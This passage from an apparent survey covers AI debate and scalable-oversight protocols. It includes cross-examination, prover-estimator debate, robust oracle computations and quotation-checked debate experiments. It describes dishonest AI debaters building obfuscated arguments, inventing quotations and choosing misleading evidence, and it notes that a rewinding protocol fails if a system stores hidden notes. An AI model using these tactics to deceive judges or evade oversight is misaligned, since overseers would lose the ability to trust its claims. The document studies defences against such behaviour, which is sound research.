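For example, suppose the input bits are 1, 1, 0 and 1. Gate 1 is the AND of the first two bits, gate 2 is the OR of the last two, and gate 3 is the AND of gates 1 and 2. All three gates output 1, but Alice needs gate 3 to be 0. If she lies only about gate 3, Bob names it. If she also writes 0 for gate 2, then gate 3 follows from its inputs, but Bob can name gate 2, because the OR of 0 and 1 is 1.

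The same argument works for any circuit. If we list the gates so that each comes after its inputs, the first gate to which Alice gives a wrong value has correct inputs, so that value can't follow from them. If Alice has told the truth, Bob has no wrong gate to name.

Naming one of 8 gates takes 3 bits, and checking it takes another 3, so the judge reads 6 bits. For 2²⁰ gates, she reads 20 + 3 = 23 bits. For n gates, she reads log₂(n) + 3 bits.

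| Gates in the circuit | Bits in Bob's choice | Bits to check the gate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 2¹⁰ (about a thousand) | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| 2²⁰ (about a million) | 20 | 3 | 23 |
| 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) | 40 | 3 | 43 |

If one gate in a million has an error, a judge who checks one gate at random will find it about one time in a million. With Bob's help, she finds it every time by reading 20 more bits. Alice still has to write a million bits, most of which the judge never reads.

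Brown-Cohen and colleagues also describe a way for Alice to write less. The debaters follow a path from the final gate back to the input. When Alice says an AND gate outputs 0, she has to name an input to it that is 0. When she says an OR gate outputs 0, Bob names an input he thinks is 1. The judge reads the whole path and the input bit where it ends, so the number of bits read depends on the circuit's depth. For a circuit with a million gates and a depth of 1,000, the judge would read 1,001 bits instead of 23.

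Cross-examination can also settle the exclusive-or questions that made feature debates fail. With 1,000 features, Alice can write the running result after each one, which takes 999 exclusive-or gates. Bob names the first wrong step, and the judge reads 13 bits. Applying the protocol this way is an inference, but Kovařík and Carey suggested a remedy of this kind, which was to let debaters make larger claims. In their example, debaters disagree about whether a picture shows a dog or a cat, and the judge may look at only one pixel. One says a brown patch is the dog's ear, and the other says it is the collar of a white cat. They continue until they disagree about the colour of a single pixel.

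Like a PCP prover, Alice has to commit to her values before Bob chooses a gate. This is harder to arrange when debaters use ordinary language. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes debates they ran with human debaters, in which a dishonest debater could make an ambiguous statement and later pick whichever meaning suited him. Their solution for AI debaters is to save a copy of the system when it makes a statement. The opponent can question the copy later, and the copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute.

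### From one gate to PSPACE

Complexity theorists had studied opposed provers long before AI debate. Kol and Raz (2014), in *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation*, credit Uriel Feige, Adi Shamir and Moshe Tennenholtz with introducing refereed games. In these games, a verifier exchanges private messages with two provers who have unlimited computing power. One prover argues that a statement is true and the other that it is false, and the model assumes the prover who is right follows the protocol. Kol and Raz suggest that a customer could use such a protocol to send a computation to two competing cloud providers and get the correct answer if at least one is reliable.

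In 1997, Feige and Joe Kilian showed that refereed games with one round can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. Games with polynomially many rounds can decide exactly those in EXP, the problems solvable in exponential time. In a one-round game, the provers answer without seeing each other's replies, an arrangement that failed for the two lawyers. One difference is that the verifier can ask each prover secret, random questions, while the judge in the lawsuit asks nothing.

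In the debate that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, the whole exchange is public and the judge tosses no coins, yet it can also settle any question in PSPACE. A single prover can convince a verifier of any true PSPACE statement too, but only if the verifier tosses coins and accepts a small risk of error. The opponent in a debate can therefore replace the randomness in an ordinary interactive proof.

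The 2018 result allows the judge to read a transcript of polynomial length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for inputs of n bits, judges who read only O(log n) bits (at most a fixed multiple of log n) can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE with an advice string of polynomial length that may depend on n but not on the particular input.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that so few bits are enough by starting from the 2018 debate and applying cross-examination to the judge's own work. After the debate, Alice writes out the computation the judge would use to reach a verdict, and Bob names one step. If the computation has nᵏ gates, the judge reads k·log₂(n) + 3 bits.

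In the other direction, suppose a judge reads a·log₂(n) bits and uses each one to decide which to read next. Across all possible values of those bits, there are fewer than nᵃ positions she could read. The debaters can leave out the rest of the transcript, and a polynomial-length table of her behavior can serve as the advice string.

The judge can't get by with much less. If any of the n input bits could affect the answer, she must be able to check any of them, which requires at least log₂(n) bits. Tossing coins would reduce this by at most about three bits, even if she accepted a one-in-three chance of error.

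The number of queries the judge needs in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol depends on the size of her computation. They say around 20 are enough for a million-bit input, however complex the problem, but 20 is roughly the minimum. If her computation has n³ gates, where n is the input length, she reads about 63 bits, which is still very little. The larger practical difficulty is that the theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find a winning argument.

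### When a lie is not worth telling

Kovařík and Carey left lies out of their model because an opponent could expose a lie. Their remark suggests a way to derive hard evidence from the threat of a check. The derivation below is an inference from that remark, not a published result.

Compared with telling the truth, suppose an undetected lie gains a debater g and an exposed lie costs him c. If the probability of exposure is q, he gains (1 − q)g − qc on average by lying. Telling the truth is therefore optimal when

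qc ≥ (1 − q)g,

or equivalently when q ≥ g/(g + c). If the cost equals the gain, exposure has to be at least 50% likely. If the cost is nine times the gain, 10% is enough.

When this condition holds for every false claim a debater might make, he makes a claim only if it is true. The judge can then treat each claim as hard evidence, with M(t) containing just the claims that are true in state t. However, these claims can stop being evidence if g grows and the penalty stays the same, because a debater may then start to lie. Playing the piano remains evidence whatever the reward, because a non-pianist can't do it.

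The penalty also has to be worse than losing the debate. A debater with the wrong answer expects to lose if he tells the truth, so if losing is the only penalty for being caught, c is 0 and the condition holds only if exposure is certain. Exposure is certain in cross-examination, where Bob can always find an error if there is one. Alice then neither gains nor loses by lying, so the judge can trust the verdict but not necessarily everything Alice wrote.

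Exposing a lie depends on both the opponent and the judge:

- The opponent has to know the truth. A defence lawyer who doesn't know the real damages can't tell which figures are false.
- The opponent has to want the lie exposed. Lipman and Seppi's assumption of conflicting preferences guarantees that someone does, but two debaters who both benefit from the same false conclusion would leave it alone.
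- The opponent has to be able to locate the lie. Knowing that a conclusion is wrong does not show which step is wrong.
- The judge's check has to be accurate, although human judges make mistakes.

If each condition holds with probability 0.9, given the ones before it, q is about 66% and the penalty must be at least about half the gain. If the opponent can locate the lie only 1% of the time, q falls to 0.7% and the penalty must be about 136 times the gain.

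The effort of checking can weaken an opponent's motive too. If looking for lies takes work and nobody ever lies, the opponent will stop looking, and lying will become worthwhile again. Suppose an undetected lie raises the debater's payoff by 10, an exposed one lowers it by 90, and looking for a lie lowers the opponent's payoff by 1. If the debate is otherwise zero-sum, exposing a lie instead of missing it raises the opponent's payoff by 100. In equilibrium, the opponent looks 10% of the time, and a debater who could gain by lying does so 1% of the time. Claims that take effort to check can therefore be very reliable, but they are not quite hard evidence.

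### A flaw that nobody can locate

Barnes and Christiano found in 2020 that dishonest debaters could build obfuscated arguments, which both sides know contain a flaw that neither can locate. Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that a fast test shows to be composite. A dishonest debater who calls it prime can claim that it has no factor below some number X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could always identify the false one as the debater kept dividing the range could factor the number, which is infeasible if factoring is hard. A judge who checks one narrow range will almost certainly find nothing wrong. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice, because an honest debater could explain why the flaw is so hard to find. However, they constructed obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions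 they studied, and could not see how to tell them from honest ones.

If Alice had to write out every step, Bob could recompute each one and find the error. But checking every possible factor of a 617-digit number would take far too many steps to write down. Debaters who divide an argument into smaller and smaller parts avoid writing it all out, but obfuscation relies on the steps they leave unwritten.

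*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol, first published in 2025, in which Bob does not need to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether his probability is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim until it reaches one that a human can judge. Alice earns more the further off Bob's probabilities are, but only if she correctly says in which direction.

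Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so his estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she hides the flaw among ten more subclaims in the next round, the error falls to about one point. She therefore gains little by hiding a flaw that she can't find either.

The same strategy lets a dishonest Bob attack a correct argument. If all ten subclaims are true and the conclusion needs all of them, he can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. The conclusion is then certainly false according to his estimates, although his probability for each subclaim is off by only ten percentage points.

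To prevent this, the protocol requires an honest prover to find a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε. The smallest possible ρ equals the fractional block sensitivity, the measure used earlier for the vote of 99 papers.

| Argument | Smallest ρ | Highest chance of a wrong conclusion if each part has a 1% chance of being wrong |
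|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support the claim | 3.9 | 3.9% |
| Ten subclaims must all be true | 10 | 10% |
| 50 of 99 papers support the claim | 50 | 50% |
| 1,000 steps must all be right | 1,000 | 100% |

If an honest prover has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim, she can win against any estimator. An honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, even when the prover's argument is unstable. In proof-system terms, the protocol loses completeness without stability but keeps soundness. Soundness holds only on average over questions, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular one.

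An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects it by defining stability using the probability that each subclaim is wrong by itself, instead of conditional probabilities.

The protocol also requires arguments that split into only a few parts at a time. Bob's computing effort is supposed to be comparable to Alice's, but the bound on it includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is now the number of subclaims in each round. For ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion. The number of debates needed to train the systems also grows with ρ. With five rounds and ρ = 4, a useful training signal would take on the order of 1,000 debates. If Bob instead picked one of ten subclaims at random in each round, he would find a single hidden flaw about once in 100,000 debates.

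A long mathematical proof is usually unstable, because one wrong step can invalidate it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and save prover-estimator debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

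## When the check is itself a human judgement

A program can check a Lean proof because people have written down the rules that every step must follow. Nobody has written down such rules for deciding whether a contract is fair or whether a paper supports a claim. A debate over a question like that ends with a person's judgement, and the protocol's guarantees depend on that judgement.

### A check that nobody can look inside

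A verifier who multiplies 83 by 97 follows a procedure that she and the prover could both write out in full. They can turn it into a circuit, encode it or prove theorems about it. Nobody has code for human judgement, and theorists model it as an oracle O that everyone can query.

Chen and colleagues use the example of an AI system that drafts a long legal contract. Whether each passage is correct is a matter of human judgement, and paying someone to read the whole contract would be too expensive for a single piece of training data. A good protocol therefore requires the person to answer very few questions.

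When a person does the checking, a proof system looks much more like a disclosure game. The economist's M(p) = {c, r} assumes that an employer recognises piano playing when she hears it, and the complexity theorist's O(u) = 1 assumes that a person can answer question u. Neither model explains how the person does this, so a theorem in either field is only as useful as its assumption is accurate. This comparison is an inference from the two kinds of model, not a published result.

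One difference is that a verifier can ask the oracle any question, while an employer can't get a candidate's evidence without the candidate. A construction in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* removes much of this difference by having the oracle sign each question together with its answer. For example, a physician could sign her judgements about an employee's medical records. An AI system could then use the signed judgements to convince an employer that the employee is fit to work at heights, without the employer having to ask the physician anything.

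The physician's signature, like the conservatory's on a diploma, is hard evidence of what she certified, but it is evidence about the employee's health only to the extent that she is right.

### Proofs that survive an oracle

A theorem relativises if it remains true when every party can query the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. *Affine Relativization* gives the intuition that the truth of such a theorem doesn't depend on whether computers are ordinary machines or can also consult an oracle. A theorem that relativises therefore covers computations that consult people, but a theorem that doesn't relativise may not cover them.

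A single prover can convince a verifier of any true PSPACE statement. This theorem, IP = PSPACE, does not relativise. Its proof turns logic into arithmetic, with 1 for true and 0 for false, so "x and y" becomes x·y, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). These formulas also have values at numbers that are not truth values. For example, x·y is 15 at x = 3 and y = 5.

The verifier relies on these extra values. Two different one-variable polynomials of degree at most 10 agree at no more than 10 points modulo a prime. If the prover misstates such a polynomial and the prime is about a million, a check at one random point misses the error at most about once in 100,000 tries.

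Suppose the formula includes the condition "a reader would find clause u misleading". The reader can judge any clause, which a computer stores as a string of 0s and 1s, but these methods also need values for inputs containing numbers such as 3 and 5, which don't correspond to any clause. Li and colleagues observe that using these methods would essentially require reading the code behind human judgement. A cleverer proof wouldn't solve the problem either, because Richard Chang and colleagues showed in 1994 that IP and PSPACE differ with probability 1 when everyone can query a random oracle.

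By contrast, the theorem that debate can settle any PSPACE question does relativise. Every such question can be written as "is there a move such that, for every reply, there is a further move, and so on, after which condition φ holds?" One debater chooses the moves and the other the replies. The judge then checks φ for the choices they made. If φ includes a question for a person, the judge asks it and never needs an answer the person couldn't give.

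Chen and colleagues quote the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team as arguing in 2025 that "an interactive proof result must relativize" to be relevant to AI safety. The team meant this as a rule of thumb for cases where the verifier is something like a person. When the code of a computation is available, the methods behind IP = PSPACE still work.

A theorem that relativises also holds for an oracle that answers at random or is always wrong, so its proof can't rely on anything we know about how people judge. The theorem guarantees only that the outcome follows from the oracle's answers, whether or not those answers are right.

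### What a single prover cannot do

In *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) study computations that take t steps and can query a random oracle. They prove that for some of these computations, the verifier in any single-prover protocol needs a number of queries that grows in proportion to t, so she saves little compared with running the computation herself. The result holds even if she can question the prover over many rounds, and even if she only needs protection from provers with limited computing power.

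A simplified version of the argument uses a contract with 1,000 passages that is acceptable only if a reader would approve every one. Suppose the reader would approve all of them in one case, but would reject a single passage, chosen at random, in a second case. In the second case, a cheating prover can run the honest prover's program and give it a false input saying that the reader approved the bad passage. The verifier then receives the same messages in both cases, unless it asks the reader about that passage.

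If she asks about k passages, her probability of accepting differs between the two cases by at most k/1,000. To be right at least two thirds of the time in both, she needs a difference of at least 1/3, so she has to ask about at least 334 passages. The cheating prover makes no more queries than the honest one, so limiting the prover's computing power doesn't help her.

This gives some formal support to the earlier argument that an employer can't make an applicant encode his history so that a single lie shows up everywhere. If the oracle's answers stand for facts about the applicant, no way of questioning him can replace checking those facts. Barbara and colleagues don't discuss evidence of this kind, so applying their work to it is an inference. An opponent who knows which passage is bad can name it.

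### Outcomes that survive some wrong answers

In July 2026, Chen and colleagues showed that one prover is enough if the outcome doesn't depend on every answer. They call a computation ε-robust if changing at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers never changes its output. One changed answer may lead the computation to ask different questions later, but only the changed answer counts towards ε.

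In the most efficient of their protocols for robust computations, the prover writes down every question and answer and commits to the list with a hash, a short string that stops him from changing it later. He then proves that the listed answers lead to the claimed output. Ordinary methods can handle this part because it involves no oracle. The verifier then picks 2/ε entries at random and asks the oracle those questions.

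If the output is false, more than a fraction ε of the listed answers must be wrong. With ε = 5%, a verifier who asks 40 questions has about a 13% chance of missing every wrong answer. These numbers are the same whether the computation involves a thousand questions or a billion.

Chen and colleagues consider robustness natural when people are the judges. People make mistakes, so a result that a few mistakes could overturn doesn't mean much. They suggest that rephrasing questions, or asking several people and taking the majority answer, could make many tasks robust. They leave turning this intuition into a theory as an open problem.

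Majority votes won't always be enough, because adding readers makes each verdict more reliable but doesn't make a single bad passage easier to find. Suppose five people judge each of the 1,000 passages, and the contract needs a majority for every passage. Three changed answers out of 5,000 can then make an acceptable contract unacceptable. The outcome is robust to at most two changes, so ε is 0.04% and the verifier has to ask 5,000 questions. With 101 people per passage, she still has to ask 4,040.

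A more lenient standard helps. If the contract may contain up to 100 bad passages and really contains 20, the outcome stays the same even if 80 answers change. The verifier then needs only 25 questions, but she may accept a contract with one ruinous clause.

Chen and colleagues also give a protocol for any efficient computation, robust or not, if the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes his questions to the oracle and another that encodes the answers. If even one answer is false, the second polynomial differs from the correct one at almost every point, so the verifier needs to query the oracle at only one random point. The PCP theorem's encoding spreads errors in a similar way, but here the spreading depends on the oracle's own structure. Any database can be extended to a low-degree polynomial, but nobody knows how to do the same for a person's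 judgements.

A newer protocol, from *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026), replaces the hash with a saved copy of the AI system. Before each question, the verifier resets the system to the moment when it had just worked out its list. The system can't adjust an answer to suit her other questions because it doesn't remember them. She still asks 1/ε questions, up to a logarithmic factor, and the protocol is sound even if the system has unlimited computing power. The protection fails if the system can store notes somewhere the reset doesn't reach.

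Guan and colleagues tested the protocol with an image classifier as the oracle. The classifier guesses a handwritten digit from six of its pixels, and each computation took a majority vote of 256 to 67 million guesses. The verifier needed about 76 queries regardless of the number of guesses, with a soundness error below one in a trillion. So few queries were enough because changing the result typically required changing about 30% of the guesses.

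The test shows that the protocol runs, but not that realistic tasks are robust, because Guan and colleagues selected images whose votes weren't close. They also note that for a simple majority vote, the verifier could have done without the prover by sampling about as many guesses herself.

| Way around the limit | What it relies on | Verifier's queries |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | An honest debater who can find the flaw | A constant number |
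| Robust computation | An outcome that survives a share ε of wrong answers | About 1/ε |
| Low-degree oracle | Answers that fit a low-degree polynomial | 1 |
| Signed answers | A signer who signs only genuine answers | None, because she checks signatures |

### Choosing what to check by how much it matters

Robustness treats every answer alike, although some may matter more than others. In October 2026, Li and colleagues combined random checks with a debate in which the opponent can also object to a fragile argument. In their example, Alice has done a research project, and one of her claims counts as true if most of the published papers in the field are correct and support it. She says two thirds of them do.

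If the claim is false, Alice must have wrongly listed at least one sixth of all the papers as supporting it. These make up at least (1/6)/(2/3), or a quarter, of her list. If her opponent Bob checks a listed paper at random, he therefore has at least a 1/4 chance of finding a false entry, even if he doesn't know which entries are false. But if Alice says that only 50 of 99 papers support the claim, Bob would have to check all 50.

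Fractional block sensitivity, or ρ, extends this reasoning to any rule for combining answers. As in the earlier vote of 99 papers, each answer has a weight, and any set of answers whose reversal would change the outcome must weigh at least 1 in total. ρ is the smallest total weight the answers can have under this condition. Bob picks one answer, each with probability equal to its weight divided by ρ. If the outcome is false, correcting Alice's wrong answers would change it. Those answers therefore weigh at least 1 in total, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

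Alice loses immediately if ρ is above an agreed limit. A limit of 4, for example, would allow her claim about two thirds of the papers but not a claim about 50 of 99. If ρ is within the limit, the debate continues with the subclaim Bob picked, which Alice breaks down in the same way. After d levels, a person judges the last subclaim.

A false claim fails with probability at least 1/ρᵈ in each run, so on the order of ρᵈ runs will probably expose it. If every claim splits into q subclaims, checking them all would take qᵈ questions. For ρ = 4, q = 99 and d = 3, ρᵈ is 64 and qᵈ is 970,299. Catching a false claim with 99% probability would take 293 runs, each requiring a person to answer one question.

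In this protocol, honesty is the best strategy for each debater, whatever the other does. This guarantee holds for each individual question, whereas prover-estimator debate is sound only on average over questions. But Alice can't defend a true claim if every argument for it is fragile. Li and colleagues think this limitation is reasonable, because an argument deserves suspicion if it depends on many uncertain judgements all being right.

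They also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do much better. Suppose ρ is at least some fixed value at every level and the final questions are all different. Then a checker who is wrong with probability at most δ must ask at least (1 − 2δ)ρᵈ questions. In the example, being right 99% of the time takes at least 63 questions.

This count includes any questions Bob asks. If he already knew every answer, he could name a false one and the judge would need to ask only one question, but Bob might have had to ask 970,299 questions to learn them all.

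An ε-robust computation has ρ of at most 1/ε, but a small ρ doesn't imply robustness. Suppose a computation collects 1,000 answers and uses only the first. Changing that one answer changes the outcome, so the computation isn't even 0.1%-robust. But ρ is 1, because Bob can put all the weight on the first answer and check it every time.

Fractional block sensitivity also fits the economists' random check. When an applicant needs n good references and the employer can call only one former boss, ρ is n. The employer catches a single lie with probability at most 1/n, which agrees with the bound that follows from Glazer and Rubinstein's L-principle. This match is an inference from the two results, and neither paper mentions it.

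### Evidence that may be missing, and checks that may err

Economists have studied unreliable evidence too, but often the uncertainty is about whether the sender has it. *Implementation with Uncertain Evidence* gives the example of a court that must set damages, which may be low, medium or high. The plaintiff may have a document that rules out low damages. She has it with probability 0.6 if the damages are medium and 0.4 if they are high.

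Suppose the damages are medium and the plaintiff wants the court to think they are high. If she shows the document only two thirds of the times she has it, the court sees it with probability 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4, the same as if the damages were high. The paper calls this a perfect deception. If the court doesn't know what the parties want, no procedure can reliably give the two cases different awards.

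A sender who withholds evidence can make a document appear less often than it should, but never more often. If high damages produced the document more often than medium damages did, a plaintiff with medium damages couldn't imitate one with high damages. The deception would also fail if high damages sometimes produced another document that medium damages never produce.

As in AI debate, if a lie is unlikely to be refuted, preventing it by punishment alone takes a large penalty. In the paper, another participant forecasts whether someone will refute the lie, which allows much smaller payments.

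In this example, the document never rules out the truth. A human judge can also misread the evidence, so her check is closer to probabilistic verification, where each lie has some chance of passing. How much the receiver can learn from a pass then depends on how many attempts the sender had.

Suppose a check passes every true claim and 10% of false ones, and half of all claims are true. If a randomly chosen claim passes, it is true with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 91%. Now suppose a sender with a false claim can privately try 20 versions, each with an independent 10% chance of passing. The probability that he finds one that passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, and he shows only that one.

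| Private attempts | Chance that a false claim yields a pass | Chance that a claim shown with a pass is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 91% |
| 5 | 41% | 71% |
| 10 | 65% | 61% |
| 20 | 88% | 53% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 50% |

If the sender gets 20 attempts, a pass barely changes the receiver's belief, even though the check is as accurate as before. To keep a liar's chance of success at 10%, the receiver would need a check that passes only about 0.5% of false items. She could instead make the sender commit to one version before the check, or insist on seeing every attempt.

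Hard evidence in the economists' sense doesn't have this problem, because a non-pianist who makes 20 attempts still can't play. Cryptographers do have to allow for it, because in many proof systems now in use, a prover can try again in private until the random challenges suit him. Guan and colleagues note that one such system therefore aims to make cheating take about 2¹²⁸ units of work. In their own protocol the prover gets one attempt, which the verifier sees, so an error probability of 2⁻⁴⁰ is low enough.

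Signed judgements would need the same precaution. If physicians sometimes disagree, an AI system could consult 20 of them and show only a signed judgement that supports its claim. The theory rules this out by assuming the oracle gives one fixed answer to each question.

### Errors that people share

Asking several readers the same question reduces random errors. If each reader is independently wrong 10% of the time, a majority of five is wrong less than 1% of the time. But if all readers are wrong about the same 10% of questions, asking five readers doesn't lower the error rate. A debater who learns which questions readers get wrong can try to end every argument on one of them.

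In a forum comment, Irving describes debate as a quick way to evaluate a computation too large for anyone to follow every branch. On this view, debate is safe only if the full computation and small variations of it would be safe, and if training produces one of those variations. Systematic bias can make the full computation unsafe, in which case a perfect protocol would only reach the wrong answer faster. Irving is particularly concerned about plans to use such methods on automated safety research, because people like to believe that a new safety scheme will work.

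If researchers know which questions mislead people, they can avoid those questions or treat the answers as cheap talk. The problem is harder when people are wrong about some small share ε of questions and nobody knows which ones.

One remedy under study at the UK AI Security Institute lets Bob overrule the human judge. He chooses a rule that marks at most a share ε of questions, and he may replace the judge's answer to any marked question with whatever he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would still hold if any share ε of the answers were wrong. This is the same idea as robustness, except that Bob looks for the most damaging errors.

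Bob's rule would be far too long to write down, so the protocol uses a saved copy of Bob. The debaters ask the copy whether to overrule a particular answer. They reset it after each question to keep its choices consistent. The judge can test the copy on a random sample to check that it doesn't overrule too often. But the copy has to work out a good rule before the debate starts, which may be very difficult.

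The limit also depends on which questions it is based on. People might be wrong about only 1% of the questions they ordinarily face, while trained debaters steer half of their arguments into that 1%. A limit based on ordinary questions would then greatly understate how often people are wrong when judging debates.

Such a limit can also give Bob too much power. The questions that bear on any one dispute are a tiny share of all the questions people face, so if Bob chooses his rule after hearing the topic, he may be able to overrule every relevant answer. Alice could then win only if she didn't need human judgement. Basing the limit on the questions that come up in debates would make this harder, but the debaters' training determines which questions come up.

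## Experiments in which some statements were checked

Disclosure games assume that receivers notice what a sender leaves out, and proof systems assume that verifiers carry out every check correctly. Experimenters have tested people and AI models as judges in exchanges where a rule or tool guarantees that some of what a speaker shows is genuine, but the speaker can otherwise say anything.

### Pixels that a debater cannot fake

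In the earliest of these experiments, now mainly of historical interest, Irving and colleagues (2018) had two programs debate which digit a handwritten image showed. Only the programs saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge, four or six in all. They could choose misleading pixels but could not alter them, so each revealed pixel was hard evidence. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen pixels.

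| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest side wins, liar free to switch digits | Honest side wins, liar tied to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The last column overstates how well debate worked, because the judge there only had to choose between two digits instead of ten. The column before it gives a fairer comparison, because the judge still had ten possible answers. The judge scored 11 to 15 points higher there than with random pixels, even though the liar chose half of the pixels it was shown.

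This judge had trained on random pixels, so it treated the debaters' chosen pixels as random too and made no sceptical inference. Its accuracy rose because the honest debater picked informative pixels.

Debaters could reveal only pixels with ink. Most successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9, for instance that a 5 was an 8 or a 4 was a 9. An honest debater could have disproved an 8 by revealing a blank spot where an 8 has ink, but the rules didn't allow it. Irving and colleagues think this probably explains the pattern. As with the piano, the evidence could prove that something was there but not that it was missing.

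Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could play a game like the cat-or-dog debate described earlier. Each debater could reveal one pixel, and a debater who didn't use it to refute a claim about a colour was in effect admitting that the claim was true. Irving and colleagues found it extremely hard to lie in this game, but they played it only informally.

### Quotations from a story the judge cannot read

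Later experiments used short stories in place of images. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues recruited 19 people, most of them student debaters, to act as both debaters and judges. The debaters read a science fiction story of about 27,700 characters and argued for two different answers to a question about it. The judge had not read the story. In each turn, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation that the website highlighted as genuine, and could assert anything in the rest.

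Debate was compared with consultancy, in which one expert argues for a single answer and the judge asks questions. The consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. Consultants could also quote, and they had twice as much space as each debater, so the total limit for each round was the same as in a debate.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used AI models as the experts and both people and models as judges. Their tool marks a quotation as verified if its exact words appear in the story, ignoring punctuation and capital letters, and as unverified otherwise. Khan and colleagues told the judges to trust only verified quotations.

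In Lipman's terms, the type is the story, and a verified quotation proves the event that the story contains those words. This may be less than the quotation seems to prove. For example, if the story contains "nobody believed he was guilty", the tool will verify the quotation "he was guilty".

A quotation also cannot prove that something is absent. To prove that a story never mentions the hero's brother, a debater would have to quote the whole story, which would take 111 turns at 250 characters each. But a single quotation that mentions the brother would refute the claim, so if a capable opponent doesn't offer one, the judge has a reason to believe the claim. A consultant has no opponent, so the judge has only the consultant's word that the brother never appears.

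Judges chose the correct answer in the following shares of cases:

| Judges and experts | No expert | One expert | Two opposed experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judging people (Michael and colleagues) | – | 74% | 84% |
| People judging GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | – | 80% | 78% |
| People judging GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Models judging GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% |

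The quotation check was the same with one expert as with two, so the difference between the last two columns comes from the opponent. In Khan and colleagues' study, people gained 18 points from having one expert and another 10 from having an opponent. Models gained 6 points from one expert and another 22 from the opponent. This division is rough, because the result for people with no expert came from a separate experiment with 24 questions. The gain from one expert also combines the effects of the checked quotations and the expert's arguments.

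Michael and colleagues found that an opponent can partly replace evidence. Human consultants quoted more in each round than the two debaters together, and consultancies revealed 5.8% of the story on average, while debates revealed 3.5%. Judges of consultancies therefore saw more genuine text but were wrong more often. Michael and colleagues suggest that a debater's claim becomes more credible when the opponent fails to refute it, so debaters need to quote less.

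A weak opponent helps judges much less. In 2023, GPT-4 quoted less than half as much as the human debaters and often repeated itself. Judges did no better with two copies of it than with one. Khan and colleagues made their models more persuasive by generating several drafts of each argument and keeping the one that a stand-in judge model rated most convincing. This raised judges' accuracy in debates and lowered it in consultancies. The models in both studies are now several generations old.

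### How much of the gain comes from the check

Khan and colleagues came closest to measuring the effect of the quotation tool. With GPT-4-Turbo as both expert and judge, they compared experts who could only quote, only argue, or do both. In both debates and consultancies, the judge was least accurate when it saw only arguments and most accurate when it saw only quotations. Adding free text to the quotations helped the side with the wrong answer.

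The arguments-only condition removed the story's own words as well as the marks that showed which quotations were genuine. To isolate the effect of checking, an experiment would have to keep the quotations and remove only the marks. No published debate experiment appears to have done this. The results support giving judges checked quotations, but they don't show how much of the benefit comes from the checking.

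Judges also have to pay attention to the marks. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges sometimes believed unverified quotations despite their instructions. Unlike a sender in a disclosure game, a model in these debates can invent a quotation, and the tool prevents harm only if the judge ignores that quotation. People may find it easier to pay attention to the marks, since 13 of the 16 human judges who answered a survey said they relied mainly on quotations.

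*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) reports an economics laboratory experiment that tests the value of verifiable messages more directly. Senders described a fact to receivers, and the experimenters varied whether senders could lie and how firmly a sender's plan for what to say bound her.

Suppose that one ball in three is red and the others are blue. The sender wants the receiver to guess red, and the receiver wants to guess correctly. If the sender cannot commit in advance to a reporting strategy, theory predicts that cheap talk conveys nothing and that verifiable messages reveal the colour through unravelling.

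If her plan binds her completely, the two rules should lead to the same result. Under cheap talk, she can say "red" for every red ball and for half the blue ones. When she can't lie, she can reveal half the blue balls and stay silent about the rest. Either way, the balls she wants the receiver to call red are equally likely to be red or blue, so the receiver may as well guess red.

Fréchette and colleagues found that people responded to commitment in the direction theory predicts, but less strongly. Some senders revealed more than predicted when messages were verifiable and less than predicted when messages were unverifiable. As a result, verifiable messages, which rule out lies, gave receivers more information even where theory predicts no difference.

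### What judges make of silence

Consultancy is the condition in the debate experiments that most resembles a disclosure game with one sender. The consultant can quote any part of the story, and the judge has to consider why he quoted some parts and not others. Judges often failed at this, and human consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled them 40% of the time.

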